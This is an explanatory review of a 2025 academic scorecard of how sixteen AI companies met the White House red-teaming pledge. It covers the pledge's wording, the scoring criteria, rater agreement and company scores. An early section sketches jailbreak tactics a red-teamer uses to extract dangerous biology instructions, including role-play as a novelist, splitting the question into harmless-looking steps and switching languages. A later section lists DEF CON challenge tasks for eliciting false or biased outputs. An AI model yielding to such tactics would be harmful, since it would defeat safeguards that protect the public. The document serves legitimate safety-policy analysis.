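# How sixteen AI companies scored on the White House red-teaming pledge in a 2025 review by Stanford, Brown and Harvard researchers

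## What the companies promised about red-teaming

Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen artificial intelligence companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. In the first, the red-teaming pledge, they promised to have their own staff and outsiders attack their AI models to look for dangers. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed about keeping the eight commitments. The wording of the red-teaming pledge is looser than the announcements of the time suggested.

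### What red-teaming is

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI model fail or cause harm in order to find its dangers. Before a developer releases a chatbot, for example, a tester with a background in microbiology might ask it how to grow a dangerous bacterium. If the chatbot refuses, she might pose as a novelist who needs a realistic scene, then break the question into a dozen harmless-looking steps, then try another language. If one of these attempts produces usable instructions, she records which one, and the developer can retrain the model or add a filter before release.

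The pledge does not define red-teaming. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued three months later, defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system" (quoted in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, 2025). That definition is broad enough to cover testing that lasts an afternoon or a year. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed industry cases and the research literature and found that significant questions remain about what the term means and what role the practice can play in regulation. They acknowledge that companies may do it well in private, but think that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater".

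In internal red-teaming, the developer's own staff attack its systems. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes Microsoft's experience of doing this with more than 100 of its products. External red-teaming brings in outsiders, such as independent experts in biology or security. OpenAI has used it for its most advanced releases since the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022.

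A bug bounty differs from both in that the company offers money to outsiders who find and report a flaw, often in a product already on the market, and does not direct where they look. The White House commitments cover bounties separately, in commitment 4, on the reasoning that weaknesses can remain after thorough red-teaming.

### Who signed, and when

Seven companies signed in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the eight that joined in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple signed last, on 26 July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). Wang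 and colleagues point out that some signatories largely do not develop models.

Most of the first seven companies already ran internal red-teaming, according to Diamond (2023), in *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*. The new part was that all seven agreed to let outside experts test their systems before release. In the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards* (2023), Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection, called it "a pretty significant commitment" to have people try to break the models and then share their methods with rival developers.

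The other seven commitments were to share information about risks with governments and other companies, protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, reward outsiders who report flaws, make AI-generated audio and images identifiable, report publicly on what models can and cannot do, prioritize research on societal risks, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

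### Commitment 1, clause by clause

The full July text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. Commitment 1 opens by promising "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems", on subjects including misuse, harm to society and national security. In-house testing alone does not meet the commitment, because it requires both internal and external red-teaming. But since the wording is "models or systems", a company could test only the finished product, with whatever filters and tools it has built around the model, and leave the bare model untested.

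The companies then promise to develop a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed red-teaming regime" for "all major public releases of new models within scope". The second phrase narrows the duty. A model used only in-house is not a public release, an update to an existing model may not count as a new one, and the text does not define "major". Commitment 1 also does not specify whether red-teaming must happen before release. The September fact sheet, by contrast, describes the companies testing their systems "before their release", and the preamble to the July text refers to a duty to make products safe before the public gets them.

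Under the pledge, the red-teaming regime has to include "drawing on independent domain experts". Domain experts are people who know the hazard, such as virologists, whether or not they know much about AI. Michael Depp, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, explained the need for them in its *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). He wrote that the listed risks are mostly old problems to which AI is a new addition, and that testing for them takes very wide expertise. The pledge has no criterion for independence, so it is unclear whether a consultant on the company's payroll would qualify.

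In designing the regime, companies promised "significant attention" to five risk areas:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as a model making it easier to develop or acquire a weapon;
- cyber capabilities, such as help in finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, with an allowance that the same abilities may be useful for defense;
- the effects of system interaction and tool use, including control of physical systems;
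- the capacity of models to copy themselves, or "self-replicate";
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination.

The list omits nuclear risks, although Wang and colleagues include them in their summary. The third and fourth items drew immediate criticism. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, said in Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech's voluntary AI safety commitments* (2023) that they did not sound like "grounded thinking about actual risks". She suspected that hype about artificial general intelligence had influenced them. Tool use, at least, has since become common in AI products.

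The commitment ends with two supporting promises. Companies will advance safety research, including work on how AI systems reach their decisions (interpretability) and on making them harder to misuse. They will also publicly disclose their "red-teaming and safety procedures" in the transparency reports that commitment 6 requires. Those reports should also include the results of adversarial testing done to judge whether a model was fit to deploy, though companies may withhold evaluations of dangerous capabilities where publishing them would be irresponsible. A company that red-teamed a model within scope and published nothing about it would therefore have broken the commitment, even if the testing was good.

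### How the September text differs from the July text

The eight companies that joined in September signed a revised document, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*. It lists the same five risk areas as the earlier version but changes which models the pledge covers and how much of the list applies to each.

The July 2023 commitments covered only generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which the text identified as GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2. Tim Fist, also at the Center for a New American Security, noted in the center's commentary that the promises did not cover a new system no better than GPT-4, and did not seem to cover narrower systems without GPT-4's range. It is also unclear whether the "current" frontier is fixed at July 2023 or rises with each release. If it is fixed, most serious new models would exceed it within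 a few years. If it rises, the pledge covers only a model that beats everything on the market, and a company that stays in second place would never have to do any red-teaming.

In September the point of comparison changed to the company's own "current most advanced model". This made sense for the new signatories, because several had no models near the frontier and would have promised almost nothing under the July scope. The new text also limits the listed risks to those "relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and adds that red-teaming should be consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations.

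An image generator shows how far apart the two texts are. The table takes DALL-E 2 as the best image model on the market.

| The new image generator is... | July text | September text |
|---|---|---|
| better than the company's previous best, but weaker than DALL-E 2 | Not covered | Covered, for relevant risks |
| better than DALL-E 2 and than anything the company has made | Covered, for all five risk areas | Covered, for relevant risks |
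| better than DALL-E 2, but weaker than a model the company has not released | Covered, for all five risk areas | Not covered, on a literal reading |

In the second row, under the July text, the company would give significant attention to whether an image generator can copy itself or help someone get a chemical weapon. Under the September text, it could set those questions aside and concentrate on others, such as whether the program draws every doctor as a man. That is sensible for an image generator but riskier for a chatbot, because the company itself judges what is relevant. A model sold for drafting sales emails may contain a good deal of information about biology, and a company could cite the "use case" to argue that the model doesn't need to be tested on pathogens.

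As the third row shows, new models were to be compared with those "currently released" under the July text, but with the best model the company had "produced" under the September text. A developer that keeps its strongest model in-house could therefore, under the September wording, release a weaker one without red-teaming it, though nothing suggests that the drafters intended this. The September text is also unclear for companies that make both chatbots and image generators. The July text set a separate bar for images, but the September text doesn't specify whether a new image model should be compared with the company's last image model or its best chatbot.

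Wang and colleagues say the September wording modified the scope of the commitments. The September documents do not state whether the first seven companies accepted the change, and the announcement that Apple had signed does not specify which text it signed.

### What the pledge leaves open

Neither version specifies how much testing a company must do. A company could hire three outsiders for a week or a hundred for six months and describe either as external red-teaming. The text describes the evaluation of models as "an open area of scientific inquiry", which is a fair reason for not prescribing a method in 2023 but does not explain why there is no minimum amount of testing.

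NPR's report, published as Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023), found no clear outline of who the outside testers would be or how companies would select them. It gave one example, the DEF CON hacking convention in Las Vegas in August 2023, where Google, OpenAI and others were to submit systems for testing.

Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the pledge does not specify which version of a model external testers get. They might examine a model months before its training ends and never see the final version, which can differ a good deal from the earlier one.

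Ee and O'Brien also noted that the commitments don't tie red-teaming results to release decisions. Senior managers can approve a launch without receiving the red team's findings. Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay 'Vigilant' on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (2023) reported that companies didn't need an outside group's approval to release a model, and had only to report risks such as bias, not remove them. A company could find that its model gives real help to someone planning a poisoning, describe its testing procedures in a report, release the model anyway, and still have kept commitment 1. Because the commitments left so much unspecified, Wang and colleagues had to write their own criteria before they could score the companies.

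### No penalty and no monitoring

The commitments carried no penalties, and the White House set up no body to check on them. Officials told Diamond at the time that there was no enforcement mechanism. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who managed the administration's AI policy, called the commitments "a bridge to where we need to go" and hoped that external red-teaming would help prepare for a government regulator to take over the testing. The companies intended the promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Jeff Zients, the chief of staff, did tell NPR that the administration would use "every lever that we have in the federal government" to enforce the commitments, but he added that legislation was needed. Biden called the promises "real" and "concrete".

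Bender criticized the commitments, telling Tech Brew that "there's no teeth here", and Brandie Nonnecke of UC Berkeley said the companies wanted to help "develop the test by which they will be graded". A New York Times report, reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *7 tech firms agree to AI safeguards after pressure from White House*, described the rules as largely "the lowest common denominator" and said every company could interpret them differently. James Steyer, who runs the child-safety group Common Sense Media, said in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (O'Brien and Miller, 2023) that many technology companies "do not actually walk the walk" on voluntary pledges.

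Others wanted to strengthen the commitments. In *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*, Morar and Trivedi (2023) gave the companies some credit for reasonably detailed statements of intent, but wanted to add target dates, interim reports, independent audits, and consequences that companies and civil society groups would define together. Fist applauded the commitments but wanted a way for companies to prove that they had met them, since a company can nominally do something without doing it well enough to reduce a risk.

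*Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary*, a lawyer's commentary published by the law firm Kelley Drye the same summer, argued that critics had overlooked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which could act against a company that broke its word. The FTC polices deceptive statements to consumers and had already brought cases against firms that falsely claimed to follow voluntary privacy programs. The commentary conceded that words like "developing" left wiggle room, but listed internal and external testing among the promises specific enough to act on at once. The argument is plausible for a company that did no testing, but much weaker for one that did a little, because the pledge set no minimum and the FTC would first have to find out what the company had done internally.

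## How the review turned the pledge into three yes-or-no tests

Jennifer Wang of Brown, Kayla Huang of Harvard, and Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford posted the full paper on the preprint server arXiv in August 2025 and revised it in September. A shorter version appeared in October in the proceedings of the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. The full version includes the scoring criteria and a justification for every score.

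### From eight commitments to 480 scores

The authors broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, yes-or-no tests each based on a passage in the White House text. Three of them cover red-teaming: internal red-teaming, external red-teaming and risk coverage. Each of the 16 companies received a 1 or a 0 on every indicator, for a total of 480 scores. The indicators count equally, so red-teaming makes up a tenth of a company's total, and a company's result on the red-teaming pledge can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%.

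The tests follow the format of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), in which Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues scored ten AI developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Wang and colleagues kept that format because narrow tests leave less to the scorer's judgment, though they concede that it loses information.

The review counted only evidence that the companies themselves had published, such as blog posts, technical reports, model cards and product policies. It excluded leaks, press reports and outside analyses. The authors considered this fairer because companies could then control their own scores by deciding what to publish. The cut-off was 31 December 2024, which gave the first signatories about 17 months to publish evidence and Apple only five.

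The authors first collected each company's main documents by hand. They then ran a script that asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, what each company had done since the start of 2023 that might fit each indicator's wording. They checked the linked documents for relevance themselves. They reviewed hundreds of documents but describe the collection as incomplete, partly because companies take pages down or bury them in their websites.

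Two of the authors independently scored every company on every indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each score. When they disagreed, all four authors discussed the case and settled on a final score. They wrote the detailed criteria as disagreements came up.

The Transparency Index team also sent companies their draft scores and let them object. Wang and colleagues describe no such step. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), companies that saw their draft scores clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 of the 100 indicators. Some companies may therefore have scored zero on a White House commitment because Wang and colleagues missed a document that the company could have pointed out.

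### The three criteria

| Indicator | Basis in the pledge | What the company's documents had to show |
|---|---|---|
| Internal red-teaming | The promise of internal red-teaming in areas including misuse, societal risks and national security | Red-teaming by staff, distinguished from external work, that covers at least those three areas |
| External red-teaming | The promise of a "detailed red-teaming regime" that draws on independent domain experts | A structured, organized exercise solely for external red-teaming, distinguished from internal work, with a description of the external team's role and activities. A bug bounty does not count |
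| Risk coverage | The promise of "significant attention" to the listed risks | "Full coverage" of the listed risk areas |

The criteria are stricter than the pledge in some places and looser in others. They require a company to describe internal and external red-teaming separately, which the pledge does not, although readers can hardly tell whether both took place without separate descriptions. The pledge's "detailed" regime covers all of a company's red-teaming, but the authors require detail only about the external part.

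The criteria are lenient in that a company could pass all three tests without publishing any findings, because a separate indicator under commitment 6 covers the results of adversarial testing.

### Google as an example

Google's flagship model in the review was Gemini 1.0. Google passed the test for internal red-teaming. Wang and colleagues cited Google's account of its company-wide red team, which tries different types of attack, and the Gemini technical report, which describes staff looking for security, safety and privacy failures.

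Google also passed the external red-teaming test. The authors cited the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, held at DEF CON in August 2023, and Google's work with a small set of independent outside groups. This was generous, because the criterion calls for a structured exercise and the authors describe the outside groups' red-teaming as "unstructured". The challenge was an organized event, but it took place four months before Google released Gemini 1.0. The source cited for it is also the organizer, Humane Intelligence, rather than Google, which seems to conflict with the rule about company sources.

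Google failed the risk coverage test. Its report discussed red-teaming on a broad range of risks, including weapons and societal harms, but left out the effects of system interaction and tool use. Because of that one omission, Google got a zero on this test, the same as a company that had published nothing. It scored two out of three on the pledge overall, or 67%.

### What a zero means

A score of 1 means the authors found company documents showing that the company had met the criterion. A 0 means they found no documents, or none with enough evidence to show this. A company could therefore have done testing and still score 0. For example, one that ran 20 internal red-teaming exercises and published only that number would get a 0, because nobody could tell which risks the exercises covered. A 1 relies on the company's own description, which the authors could not check against what its testers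 did.

The review scored companies on what they disclosed. The researchers write that only commitment 6 obliged companies to publish anything, so a company might keep its other promises and leave no public evidence. They consider the method appropriate anyway, because the commitments were public and prominent and the companies had spoken in favor of transparency.

Commitment 1 includes its own disclosure promise, in both the White House's July text and the September one, so a zero for red-teaming is reasonable for a company that tested a model within scope but did not disclose how. The researchers did not use this argument, though it is better than the one they gave.

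Model-weight security is a harder case because in commitment 3 the companies promised to guard their weights but not to describe how, and too much detail could help a thief. A company with excellent security that disclosed nothing about it would score 0% without having broken its word. Wang and colleagues accept that full openness could undermine security, but point out that at least one company met each indicator, so the others could probably disclose more.

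### Where the tests and the pledge don't match

None of the three red-teaming indicators covers timing. A company that launched a chatbot in March and first red-teamed it in June could pass all of them. The authors don't discuss this, although they summarize the commitments as including a duty to ensure products are safe before release. The indicators probably omit timing because each was taken from the wording of a commitment, and commitment 1 doesn't specify when testing must happen. The closest thing to a timing test is a commitment 6 indicator, which a company passes by publishing the results of the adversarial testing it used to judge whether a model was fit to deploy. Google failed it because the Gemini report mentioned three types of external testing without giving the results.

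Scoring each company on a single flagship model is another weak point. The pledge applies to "all major public releases" within scope, but a company could test its flagship carefully, release five other models untested, and lose no points. Wang and colleagues reply that the September text refers to each company's most advanced model, that the July text names several flagships, and that many companies build most of their AI products on their flagships. They acknowledge that other models may also be in scope.

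This is a defensible way to keep the work manageable, but some of the choices are odd. For Google, the review used Gemini 1.0, which was a year old by the end of 2024 and no longer the company's best model, since Google had released Gemini 1.5 and an early version of Gemini 2.0. For Microsoft, it used Phi-4, a small model well behind the industry's best. Microsoft signed the July text, which covers only models that surpass the industry frontier, so it probably had no duty under the pledge to red-team Phi-4 or to publish anything about it.

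The review also required companies to cover all the listed risks, which seems a fair reading of the pledge for the July signatories. A company that promised significant attention to tool use and never tested it has not given it much attention. It might answer that it considered the risk when designing its tests and found it negligible, but it could have published that reasoning.

The companies that signed in September promised less, because the White House's revised text limits the list to relevant risks. Wang and colleagues quote a passage without that condition beside their criterion, and they applied the same criterion to all 16 companies. Adobe, for instance, signed in September, and its flagship model was the image generator Firefly Image 3. To pass, Adobe would have had to describe red-teaming that tested whether Firefly can copy itself. Wang and colleagues don't address the mismatch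 and describe the commitments as essentially the same in all three rounds of signing. They also criticize the White House for giving identical commitments to companies with very different businesses, and the same criticism can fairly be made of their own criterion.

### Companies to which a commitment does not apply

A company whose models produce only text has nothing to watermark under commitment 5, so the researchers generally gave it all four points for that commitment by default. Similarly, they gave Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, all three points for model-weight security because, to their knowledge, it was not a frontier model developer. But they gave Palantir three zeros on red-teaming, explaining that they had found no relevant evidence.

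One could argue for treating the two commitments differently. Palantir can't protect weights it doesn't have, but the pledge covers "models or systems", and Palantir has a system that people could attack, its AI platform AIP, which the authors scored as its flagship. The authors don't make this argument, though, and the duty to build a red-teaming regime applies only to new models within scope, of which Palantir may have had none. A reader could reasonably conclude that Palantir should have received points by default for both commitments or for neither.

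The paper is also inconsistent about Palantir's score. Its text lists Palantir among 11 companies with 0% on model-weight security, but the table of Palantir's scores shows full marks. The conference version gives two averages for that commitment, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. With 48 points available, the difference is three points, the number Palantir received by default. Wang and colleagues seem to have changed Palantir's scores late without updating every figure.

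Default points also make commitments harder to compare, because they raise the averages for watermarking and weight security but not for red-teaming. Leaving out the scores that don't apply would have been cleaner. The authors released all 480 scores with their justifications, so anyone who prefers that method can recalculate the averages.

### How often the two scorers agreed

The two scorers gave the same initial score in 363 of 480 cases, or 75.6%. Wang and colleagues call this "substantial agreement" and attribute the disagreements mainly to ambiguous commitments and differences in how much detail companies published.

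The figure is less impressive than it looks, because two people scoring at random would also agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that the scorers agreed no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agreed. The review does not report kappa, but the final scores allow an estimate. The researchers awarded 256 of the 480 points, or 53.3%. If each scorer also gave a 1 in 53.3% of cases, both would give a 1 by chance in 28.4% of cases and a 0 in 21.8%, for a chance agreement of 50.2%. The scorers' actual agreement was 75.6%, so kappa is (0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502), or about 0.5.

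This is an estimate, because it relies on the final scores and not on the two scorers' initial ones. It is fairly robust, since kappa would still be between 0.49 and 0.53 if each scorer gave a 1 in 40% to 60% of cases.

On a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, "substantial" agreement starts at a kappa of 0.61, just above the "moderate" range of 0.41 to 0.60. *Inter- and intraobserver agreement of three classification systems for lateral clavicle fractures*, a study of collarbone fractures, reproduces the scale. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reached the "substantial" level, with a kappa of 0.67 and raw agreement of 85.2%. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, advises against such labels, partly because how much agreement is needed depends on the context.

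Two scorers disagreed on 24.4% of scores for the White House commitments, compared with 10.6% in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Some of that gap was probably unavoidable, because vague promises are harder to score than indicators that researchers have written for scoring.

The final scores should be more reliable than a kappa of 0.5 suggests, because all four authors discussed each of the 117 disputed cases. Another team might still have settled some of them differently. The paper gives no separate agreement rate for red-teaming. If the scorers disagreed as often on red-teaming as they did overall, they disagreed on about 12 of the 48 red-teaming scores, and changing one score moves a company's result on the pledge by 33 percentage points.

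## The red-teaming scores and where they rank

The sixteen companies earned 17 of the 48 points available for red-teaming, or 35%. Seven companies passed the test for internal red-teaming, eight passed the test for external red-teaming, and only Anthropic and OpenAI passed the test for risk coverage.

### Scores by company

| Company | Flagship model or system | Internal | External | Risk coverage | Score |
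|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| OpenAI | o1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 67% |
| Meta | Llama 3.3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 67% |
| Nvidia | Nemotron-4 340B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 67% |
| Amazon | Nova | 1 | 0 | 0 | 33% |
| Cohere | Command R+ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 33% |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 33% |
| Scale AI | Donovan | 0 | 1 | 0 | 33% |
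| Stability AI | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 33% |
| Adobe | Firefly Image 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Apple | Apple Intelligence models | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| IBM | Granite 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Inflection | Inflection 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Palantir | AIP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Salesforce | XGen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| **Companies passing** | | **7** | **8** | **2** | **35%** |

More companies passed on external than on internal red-teaming because Cohere, Scale AI and Stability AI got the external point but not the internal one. All three got the external point for taking part in the same hacking event in Las Vegas. The result is odd because most of the first seven signatories already had staff doing red-teaming in 2023, and outside testing was the new part of the pledge.

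The companies that signed in July 2023 earned 12 of 21 possible points on red-teaming, or 57%. The eight that signed in September earned 5 of 24, or 21%, and Apple earned none. Wang and colleagues found a similar gap across all eight commitments. They doubt that the extra two months explain the gap and suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better. The exception is Inflection, which signed in July and scored zero on red-teaming.

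### Companies that reported testing and scored zero

Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises and two external ones, but got no points. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that the internal exercises covered misuse, societal risks and national security, as their criterion requires. They also couldn't tell whether the external exercises were structured and organized. Salesforce might have earned two points by publishing a page describing what the testers did, if the exercises were as broad as the criterion requires.

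Inflection wrote that its safety team pressure-tests its models, that it commissions outside experts to red-team them, and that it was expanding its work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. But it gave too little detail to earn a point on any of the three indicators. Adobe described internal red-teaming of its image generator, Firefly, but didn't make clear which risks its staff looked for. It also worked with outside security researchers, partly through a bug bounty, but the authors didn't consider this an organized external exercise.

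Stability AI's model card for Stable Diffusion 3.5 mentions red-teaming but doesn't specify whether staff or outsiders did it. The work earned no point on either the internal or the external indicator, even though it must have been one or the other. The company got its external point for the Las Vegas event.

Scale AI sells red-teaming to other developers and worked on OpenAI's GPT-4, but the researchers found no description of internal red-teaming for Donovan, Scale's own system for military and intelligence planning. The resulting zero seems fair because the pledge concerns a company's own models and systems.

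The authors were stricter with some companies than with others. They gave Microsoft the internal point because it has an AI red team that identifies "safety and security vulnerabilities" in its latest models. This justification leaves out societal risks and national security, and they denied Salesforce the point for that kind of gap. The Microsoft post they cite may well contain more, but readers can't tell from the score table why one company passed and the other failed.

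Several companies failed on risk coverage because they left out one or two areas. Google left out tool use. Meta described red-teaming for a range of risks, including weapons, but not for tool use or self-replication, the two items on the White House list that Emily Bender had criticized as remote from actual risks. Nvidia had bigger gaps, with too little on weapons and cyber capabilities.

The authors looked at PyRIT, Microsoft's software framework for red-teaming generative AI, and found that it did not cover self-replication. This is weak evidence about whether Microsoft tested Phi-4 for self-replication, because the areas a tool covers can differ from those a company tests.

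### Red-teaming compared with the other commitments

| Rank | Commitment | Points | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watermarking and provenance | 59 of 64 | 92% |
| 2 | Public reporting | 72 of 112 | 64% |
| 3 | Research on societal risks | 35 of 64 | 55% |
| 4 | Information sharing | 34 of 64 | 53% |
| 5 (tied) | Red-teaming | 17 of 48 | 35% |
| 5 (tied) | Addressing society's greatest challenges | 17 of 48 | 35% |
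| 7 | Third-party reporting of flaws | 11 of 32 | 34% |
| 8 | Model-weight security | 11 of 48 | 23% |

Red-teaming scored well below the top four commitments and barely above third-party reporting. Provenance would score above 80% even without the companies that got default points.

The red-teaming scores are the same in both versions of the paper, but the authors changed some other scores, which raised the overall average from 52.3% in the first version to 53.3% in the second. The five extra points were for model-weight security and information sharing. Some figures in the paper still show the older averages for both, including 50% for information sharing.

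The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, averaged 67% on red-teaming, compared with 17% for the other ten companies. The members also scored higher on the other commitments. Although the pledge was largely written with leading developers' models in mind, red-teaming ranks sixth of eight among the members, behind commitments such as third-party reporting and research on societal risks, which both average 75%. It also ranks sixth among the other ten companies.

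Red-teaming's exact rank is uncertain because several of its 48 scores are doubtful. If it lost one point, it would fall to seventh, and if it gained one, it would be alone in fifth place.

### The 2023 Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge

Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI earned their external points only by taking part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. Business Wire's *Generative Red Team Challenge Opens Next Friday at DEF CON 31* gives the dates as 11 to 13 August 2023, a month before the four companies made their commitments. AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists, organized the challenge with SeedAI and Humane Intelligence.

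According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people took part, including 220 community college students. Each had 50 minutes to complete as many of 21 tasks as possible. One task, "Bad Math", was to get a model to make a mathematical error. Others were to get it to describe an invented mountain range as real, or to assert that one group of people was less valuable than another. A panel of judges awarded points, and the three highest scorers each won a graphics card worth about $4,500.

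AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap* describes the format as "capture the flag", a type of hacking contest in which players choose tasks from a board. The organizers agreed with the companies to anonymize the models and delay disclosing flaws for six months. They had planned to test image generators but dropped them because disturbing images affect people more than text does.

In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, Mislove (2023) wrote for the White House science office that the event "aligns with" the companies' commitments, including the one on testing by independent experts. He added that the organizers would give the companies the data to help them improve their models. If every participant used the full 50 minutes, they spent about 1,870 hours testing in total, or some 230 hours for each of the eight companies that supplied models.

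The organizers were more modest a year later, writing in AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* that participants in 2023 had found "single examples of the model behaving poorly", and that such exploratory work "isn't a proper evaluation of the model's performance". *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, similarly describes the 2023 tasks as "broadly accessible" and contrasts them with the more procedural 2024 event, in which participants practiced reporting flaws in a single model. This doesn't settle the matter, because the companies had promised red-teaming, and a single example of a dangerous answer is a valid red-teaming result.

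A bigger problem is that the pledge calls for "independent domain experts", and a student with 50 minutes and a list of tasks is independent but usually not an expert in biology or weapons. The testing also left out much of what the White House wanted experts for. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) lists the subjects as information integrity, privacy and societal harm, which are worthwhile but don't cover those areas of expertise.

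The event fits part of the review's criterion, because it was organized for external red-teaming and the organizers published plenty about the testers' role. As in Google's case, though, the company should have provided the description itself. Nvidia could have met that requirement, since its *Strength in Numbers* explains that thousands of people would try to draw unethical or inappropriate responses from the models.

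How good a claim each company has to the point depends on what it contributed:

- Cohere and Nvidia supplied language models, so outsiders did attack something they had built. But their flagship models in the review came out in 2024, and the participants could not have tested them.
- Stability AI also supplied a language model. Its flagship is an image generator, the type of model that the organizers had excluded.
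- Scale AI supplied no model. It built the platform on which participants tested everyone else's.

Scale AI's point is the hardest to defend. Like Scale AI, Microsoft took part without supplying a model. According to AI Village, the organizers included Microsoft because of its excellent AI red team. Wang and colleagues gave Microsoft no external point because they could not tell whether outside experts had red-teamed its models. By the same reasoning, Scale AI would have scored zero.

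Cohere and Nvidia have a reasonable case under the wording of the criterion, but a weak one under the pledge. The companies promised a red-teaming "regime" for all major releases, and one weekend at a convention before they signed does not meet that commitment.

### Doubts about Amazon and Anthropic

Amazon's score may be too low. The researchers gave it a zero for external red-teaming because they found none, yet they mention some in another row of the same table. The zero could still be right if Amazon gave too little detail, but that isn't the reason given in the table. With a point for external red-teaming, Amazon's score would rise to 67%.

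Anthropic, by contrast, may not have earned its point for risk coverage. The criterion requires full coverage, but the justification for Anthropic's score doesn't name every area on the White House list. The researchers may have shortened their explanation, so the score could still be correct. But Google and Meta lost this point over missing areas, so the researchers should have shown where Anthropic covered each one. OpenAI's point has a firmer basis because the researchers found all the areas in the external red-teaming section of its o1 system card.

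### Two recalculations

The paper does not include the following recalculations. They change only the red-teaming scores and leave the other seven commitments as published.

| Basis | Internal | External | Risk coverage | Total | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 7 | 8 | 2 | 17 of 48 (35%) | Tied fifth |
| Without the four Challenge points | 7 | 4 | 2 | 13 of 48 (27%) | Seventh |
| With credit for any testing mentioned | 12 | 13 | 2 | 27 of 48 (56%) | Third |

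Under the stricter version, Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI would lose their points for external red-teaming, and only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would still earn them. Of the eight commitments, only model-weight security would then score lower than the red-teaming pledge.

The more lenient version credits any internal or external testing that the authors mention in their tables, however thin the description. Five companies, including Adobe, gain a point for internal testing, and five, including Amazon, gain one for external testing. Inflection and Salesforce gain both. Risk coverage stays at two, because a bare mention of red-teaming doesn't show which risks a company tested for.

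Red-teaming probably got its better reputation because most companies show signs of having done some. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 article for which MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done. The magazine found more evidence of steps on red-teaming and watermarking than on information sharing and reporting. A company can establish that it has a red team by answering a journalist, but the review's criteria also require it to have published what the team covered.

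Third place would be precarious, though, because the lenient version applies the lower standard only to red-teaming. One point fewer would drop red-teaming to fourth, and one more point for research on societal risks would tie the two at 56%.

Microsoft scored zero for empowering its trust and safety team despite creating a responsible AI council, and Inflection scored zero for advancing safety research despite belonging to an industry working group on AI safety. Giving both companies credit would put research on societal risks ahead of red-teaming. Three extra points for information sharing would move that commitment ahead too, leaving red-teaming back in fifth place with a score of 56%.

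## Other evidence on whether the models were tested

Melissa Heikkilä's July 2024 article in MIT Technology Review gave a more favorable account of red-teaming. Six of the first seven signatories, all but Inflection, answered her questions. As Wang and colleagues note, she also found that the companies had invested in safety research.

Wang and colleagues write that their results largely agree with hers. But she found red-teaming among the stronger commitments and public reporting among the weaker ones, while in their results public reporting came second of eight and red-teaming tied for fifth.

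Much of the difference on red-teaming comes from which companies the journalist asked. The six that replied are the Frontier Model Forum members, which averaged 67% on the pledge in the review, compared with 35% for all sixteen signatories. All six earned the point for internal red-teaming, and a company can truthfully tell a journalist that it red-teams its models without saying whether outsiders tested them or which risks the tests covered.

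The evidence differed too, because Heikkilä relied on short replies from the companies and not on published documents.

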